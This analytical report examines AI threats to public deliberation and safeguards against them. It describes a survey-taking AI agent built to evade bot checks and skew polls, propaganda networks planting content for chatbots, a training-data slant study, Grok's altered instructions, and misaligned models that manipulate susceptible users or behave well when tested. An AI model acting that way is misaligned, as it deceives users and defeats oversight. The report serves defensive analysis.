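The organisers of an assembly can check who its members are, whereas online surveys often rely on tests meant to catch bots and careless respondents. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes surveys as an invented person. The agent remembers its earlier answers, makes typing mistakes and matches its writing to the person's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and AI systems to type the first five digits of pi, and the agent typed 17 every time. The agent would also follow instructions to skew a poll.

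Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing one survey is much easier than remaining undetected in a managed panel, where a company tracks each respondent's identity, device and behaviour over time. They also criticise Westwood for withholding the code. One of the five researchers works for Prolific, which runs such a panel, and another used to advise it, but their distinction is sound. It suggests that the greatest danger is to public consultations that accept answers from anyone with the link. If 1,000 real people answered a consultation on AI inspections and 55% were in favour, 101 fake responses against would reverse the majority.

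Random selection makes it harder for an attacker to get AI participants into a deliberation, though less so when few people reply. Taiwan's organisers texted 200,000 numbers and received valid replies from under 1% of them. An attacker who controlled one in every thousand phone numbers nationwide could expect to receive about 200 of those invitations. If an AI accepted them all, it would make up about 10% of the volunteers. The AI would then have to pass as human in a live discussion, and organisers could ask for identity documents or personhood credentials before giving anyone a seat.

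### Does slow, face-to-face discussion help?

People might resist AI persuasion better in slow, face-to-face deliberation than in mass debate. Nobody has run a proper test, which would give some assemblies a slanted AI adviser, give the same adviser to similar people at home, and compare how far each group's opinions moved.

The indirect evidence partly supports the claim. In the 2026 UK experiments, the AI lost its lead over elite debaters when it had to write at human speed and length. An assembly imposes a similar limit on arguments that reach members through other people, because speakers take turns. On the Stanford platform that Taiwan used, turns last up to 45 seconds. Newig's review also suggests that time and competing experts help people resist undue influence, although it covered human experts, not AI.

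The limit on speed no longer applies when members question an AI assistant privately in their hotel rooms. A longer assembly gives them more time to check claims, but also more evenings to consult one.

Meeting in person may matter less than taking time to deliberate. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which participants were as satisfied with online deliberation as with in-person deliberation, and shared speaking turns as equally. They also studied two large online polls covering 32 countries. On at least 93% of questions, discussion changed who agreed with whom more than answering the survey twice did. Against AI, the main advantages of a physical room are probably practical, since organisers can see that members are human and can ask them to put their phones away.

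Jurors hear evidence from opposing sides, and judges forbid them to do their own research. An assembly could likewise ask members not to consult AI assistants before the vote, and have people answer their factual questions, as neutral fact-checkers did in Dallas. A legislature can't isolate its members this way, because they serve for years in constant contact with staff, lobbyists and others. That gives a misaligned AI more chances to influence them. But voters can remove legislators, and rival parties have good reason to expose one another's mistakes. Assembly members don't face re-election and receive little press attention, so a slant in their briefing might go unnoticed for longer.

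### Small, expensive and mostly advisory

The OECD counted 716 deliberative processes in 28 countries between 1979 and 2023, involving just over 80,000 randomly selected citizens in total. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of weekly users, so they reach about 80,000 people every few minutes.

Assemblies are also expensive. Involve, a British charity that runs them, lists typical costs that total £46,000 to £77,500 for experts, venue, preparation, meetings and reporting, plus about £75 a day paid to each member. A government could afford this for a few major decisions, but not every time a misleading claim spreads.

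Most assemblies can only advise. A study in Pfeffer's *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?* (2026) concluded that assemblies have rarely led to more ambitious climate policy. This weakness offers some protection, since attackers gain little by capturing a body that politicians can ignore. Giving assemblies more power would make them more useful, but also more attractive targets.

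The German-speaking region of Belgium has tried to guard against this. Its parliament must formally consider recommendations from its citizens' assemblies and justify any rejection. A separate council of 24 former assembly members, chosen by lot, organises and monitors the assemblies. An attacker who captured one body would therefore still have to get past the other.

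## What protects people when the manipulator is their own assistant?

A manipulative assistant avoids most of the defences that democracies built against foreign states. States already plant claims for chatbots to repeat, and one assistant pushed a political message after an employee of its developer changed its instructions. Outside audits and second opinions from rival systems offer the best protection so far. Both work less well when every system relies on the same bad source, and a misaligned model might behave well whenever someone tests it.

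### Why the four safeguards miss this channel

An assistant that is openly an AI can manipulate its user without a forged file or fake account, so provenance checks and integrity teams have nothing to find. Citizens' assemblies reach too few people to make up for this. The conversation is also private, so nobody else can object to a misleading answer as other readers might under a social media post.

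AI answers also make people less likely to check sources, a habit that media literacy courses try to teach. *Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (Şimşek, 2026) cites evidence that people are nearly twice as likely to follow links to sources when Google shows no AI Overview, the summary above its search results. By December 2025, AI search tools reached 24% of the general population and 40% of adults under 25 each week.

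### How a fake video became an answer

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student, identified as Zyon Lewis, accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video was probably made with AI, and independent researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the operation behind the Armenian campaigns. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported on 21 October that the real Lewis had denied being the man in the video.

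Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the false claim when asked whether Talarico had faced accusations of sexual abuse, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. Google's AI Overview repeated it too, citing pages that didn't mention the matter. X had removed the account by then or soon afterwards, but suspending an account doesn't correct the answers an AI gives. Google and Microsoft had both announced election safeguards the month before.

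The chatbots probably found the claim by searching the web, since developers don't retrain their models overnight. Researchers call a topic with little reliable information a "data void". An invented scandal creates its own data void, because at first the only pages about it are the ones spreading it. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis and used to direct the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without aiming at them. She wants chatbots to tell users when information is scarce, as many search engines do. Nobody has measured how many voters saw the false answers or whether they affected any votes.

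### Content planted for AI systems

*TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports that Russia's Portal Kombat network, also known as Pravda, has more than 190 sites and published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, almost 10,000 a day, and that these were apparently meant more for AI systems than for human readers. The TildeOpen developers therefore removed the network's sites from their model's training data.

In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 of the network's false stories. The AI Incident Database reports that the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 34% of cases, refuted it in 48% and gave no answer in 18%. Seven of the ten chatbots cited Pravda articles as sources.

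*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller problem. The researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots on one day in April 2025, repeating each question from two countries. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 8% of the answers, most of which warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation source. Almost all the citations were in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, such as particular claims about biological laboratories in Armenia.

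They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda for lack of better sources, and see little evidence that the network has corrupted the models. They also criticise NewsGuard for withholding its full list of questions, choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and failing to separate claims that chatbots repeated from those they flagged as false.

The study by Alyukov and colleagues was small and entirely in English, but five of its questions came from NewsGuard's own report, so easier questions can't fully explain the lower figure. Ordinary users probably don't often encounter planted claims. The exceptions are most likely to involve obscure subjects and breaking news, which includes false accusations made just before an election. A state can also deliberately exploit a data void (a lack of good sources), and a voter who receives a false answer is no better off if that lack was the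 cause.

Later audits show that chatbots still repeat many falsehoods when asked about them. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots repeated false news claims 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among questions they did answer, the error rate rose from 26% (18% of all questions, out of the 69% answered) to 35%. Roughly half of the increase therefore came from chatbots answering questions they would previously have declined.

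NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate at more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. In July, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often. The two audits used different questions and scoring, so they don't establish a trend. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

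Developers can reduce the problem by choosing sources more carefully. Amazon's Alexa+ repeated no falsehoods in another NewsGuard audit, and Amazon credited its partnerships with news agencies and more than 200 local newspapers. Blocking individual sites works less well. The Decoder reports that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network.

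States also influence chatbots through the text used to train them. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open training collection matched media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Training a version of Meta's Llama on as few as 6,400 such documents made its Chinese-language answers more favourable to the government than the original model's answers nearly 80% of the time. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary training, where the same documents would be mixed with far more text from other sources.

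Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine people compared pairs of answers about China without knowing the original languages, and rated the answer to the Chinese version of the question as more favourable to China in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models' answers in the local language favoured the government more where the press was less free. The cross-country result is only a correlation, but it suggests a government can influence AI answers abroad just by controlling its own press. A filter that removes covert propaganda sites would leave most of the material from that press in place.

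### Grok and South Africa

A developer can steer an assistant much more directly by changing its instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when X users asked about baseball or video games. Newsday (2025) reports that the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?" and got an answer about attacks on white farmers.

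xAI explained that an employee had made an unauthorised change directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The answers echoed views that the company's owner, Elon Musk, had often expressed. Three months earlier, xAI had also blamed an employee when Grok received instructions to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Even if the company's account is accurate, one employee was able to change what a popular assistant told its users about politics.

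People noticed Grok's behaviour because it made nearly identical points in public replies to unrelated questions. Golbeck thought the response came up more often than intended because somebody had made a mistake. If it had appeared only in private conversations about South Africa, users might have taken it for an ordinary answer. In the eight-week field experiment, a similar attempt to insert remarks changed few minds, but future assistants may have better opportunities to influence people. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) warns that assistants with access to people's emails, calendars and past conversations could subtly steer them towards a product or political view.

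### Which protections work against whom

No study has compared the protections for assistants directly, so these ratings are estimates based on how each one works.

| Protection | State that plants content | Developer that steers its assistant | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Weak, because new claims appear later | Weak if the developer tests itself | Moderate, unless the model recognises the test |
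| Rules on even-handedness | Moderate | Weak, because the developer can ignore them | Weak if training failed to instil them |
| Published instructions | None | Moderate, if complete | None |
| Limits on length or speed | Weak | Moderate, if the law requires them | Moderate against long arguments |
| Outside audits | Strong for known falsehoods | Strong for consistent slants | Moderate, unless it treats auditors differently |
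| A rival system's answer | Weak on breaking news | Strong, unless developers share an interest | Strong, unless the systems share a flaw |

### Tests before release

Google DeepMind (2026) tests models for manipulation with human participants. Researchers record people's opinions, randomly assign each participant to a conversation with an AI or to a comparison group without one, then measure whether their opinions and behaviour changed. They explicitly instruct some of the models to manipulate, but not others. They measure both how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how often the model attempts it (propensity).

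For a misaligned model, the more relevant measure is how often it manipulates people without explicit instructions to do so. But an average across typical volunteers could miss a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained, which manipulated only susceptible users. A model might also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

Google DeepMind's safety framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a higher risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. In September 2025, the company added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

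That level remains in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026 and the latest that the company lists. The framework lists the level under misuse. A separate section on misalignment covers stealth, situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) and AI research ability. Both sections could therefore fail to cover a model that manipulates people for its own ends.

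The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion, and its highest danger level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped the category. The company argued that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi rejected this position, arguing that the need for wider social responses doesn't excuse the developer from acting. An AI safety researcher defended the change to Fortune (2025), saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and that terms of service can deal with misuse. But terms of service bind customers, so they don't protect people when the model itself is at fault.

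OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a newer document, again includes harmful manipulation, alongside cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI probably included manipulation again because these are the four risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

### What EU law requires

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban applies only if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

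The ban applies both to systems designed to distort behaviour and to those that have that effect. According to the Act's preamble, a company need not have intended the harm, so the ban could cover a misaligned model. But a regulator would still have to show that the technique was manipulative and that significant harm was likely. Both would be hard to prove against an assistant that only omitted the best arguments for a bill.

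The code of practice, published in July 2025, applies earlier, when a developer assesses a model's risks. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess and reduce the risk of harmful manipulation from their most advanced models. The code describes this risk as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It mentions both large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so developers should consider a model's influence on a parliamentary committee as well as on voters. Signing is voluntary, but the Act requires developers of these models to manage such risks whether or not they sign.

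### Rules and published instructions

Developers also write rules for how their assistants should handle politics. OpenAI instructs its models to focus on evidence from reliable sources, and Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to give balanced information and point out when sources conflict. Such rules help against planted claims if the model follows them. In one of NPR's tests, Meta AI presented an invented story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as reporting by a real magazine, and didn't warn until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation.

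A developer's rules can also introduce a slant. After the South Africa episode, Grok's published instructions were to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". An instruction like that might make a chatbot more independent or more receptive to fringe sources, and testers have to check its answers to find out.

Publishing an assistant's standing instructions lets outsiders look for secret orders like those in the eight-week experiment. xAI promised to do this after the May episode, and Willison reports that Anthropic's public archive goes back to July 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found no published instructions from Google DeepMind or Meta for their most advanced systems.

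Publishing an assistant's instructions only helps if the published version is complete. In July 2025, xAI partly blamed a line in Grok's instructions for a series of antisemitic posts, but Willison found that the line was missing from the published history. Published instructions also can't reveal a slant that comes from training, and neutral ones may give outsiders false confidence in a misaligned model.

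### Shorter and slower answers

When researchers limited an AI's responses to human speed and length, it was no longer more persuasive than elite debaters. A developer or regulator could impose a similar limit on political conversations. Software outside the model could enforce it, so it would work whatever the model's aim. But the AI could still be as persuasive as the debaters, who were persuasive themselves, and it could still mislead someone in a single sentence.

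Limiting assistants to a human's typing speed could greatly inconvenience users, and few people would accept it in an assistant they use for work. Applying the limit only to political subjects would be less annoying, but somebody would have to decide what counts as political, and a user who wanted a full explanation of a tax proposal would get a worse answer.

### Outside audits

Auditors can check whether an assistant repeats known falsehoods by asking about them and comparing its answers with a fact-check. To detect a slant in answers that contain only true statements, they need to ask pairs of questions that differ only in the side they favour. People who don't know the purpose of the test can then judge which side receives the better answer.

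Suppose a fair assistant would favour each side half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting one that favours a particular side in a share p of the pairs, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly:

**n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²**

Detecting bias in an assistant that favours one side 60% of the time would take about 190 pairs of questions. If the assistant favours one side only 52% of the time, the number rises to about 4,900. Software can ask that many questions quickly, though judging the answers takes longer.

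Euronews (2026) reports that the research group Policy Genome found that the amount of propaganda chatbots repeated also varied with the language of the question. An October 2025 audit in five languages by ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, found Russian state-attributed sources in 18% of answers.

ISD's researchers opened new accounts so that earlier searches wouldn't affect the results. This makes an audit fairer, but it can't show how an assistant treats someone whose conversations it has remembered for months. If an assistant misleads only certain users, asking thousands more questions from new accounts won't reveal it. Volunteers could donate real conversations to auditors, or developers could give auditors protected access to a sample, although both would raise privacy concerns.

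### Asking a rival system

A second assistant can supply facts that the first one left out. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, suggests asking the same chatbot to look at the evidence again, because its second answer is usually better. Asking again can correct a careless mistake, but a slanted assistant may repeat its slant.

Checking one assistant's answer with another helps little when both search the web on a topic with little coverage. A Texas voter who checked Gemini's answer about Talarico with Copilot could have received the same false claim twice. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, six of ten chatbots repeated an invented story about Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament. Someone who got the story from one of them and then asked another of the ten at random would have had a five-in-nine chance of getting it again.

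Differences between systems are more useful on well-covered events. Lawfare describes a test in which leading chatbots correctly identified the massacre in the Ukrainian town of Bucha as a Russian atrocity, except for the Chinese system DeepSeek, which repeated China's official position. A user who compared DeepSeek with any of the others would have seen the disagreement.

Competition should also help against a developer that favours its own products or politics, because its rivals have no reason to copy that slant and good reason to expose it. But developers' interests may coincide on AI regulation. If several companies opposed a bill requiring outside inspections, their assistants might all play down its benefits.

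A second opinion from another AI system protects against a misaligned model only if that system doesn't have the same fault. Sycophancy, for example, could affect every model trained on people's ratings. A parliamentary clerk who wants to check an AI-written briefing on inspections would therefore do better to ask a human inspector than a second chatbot.
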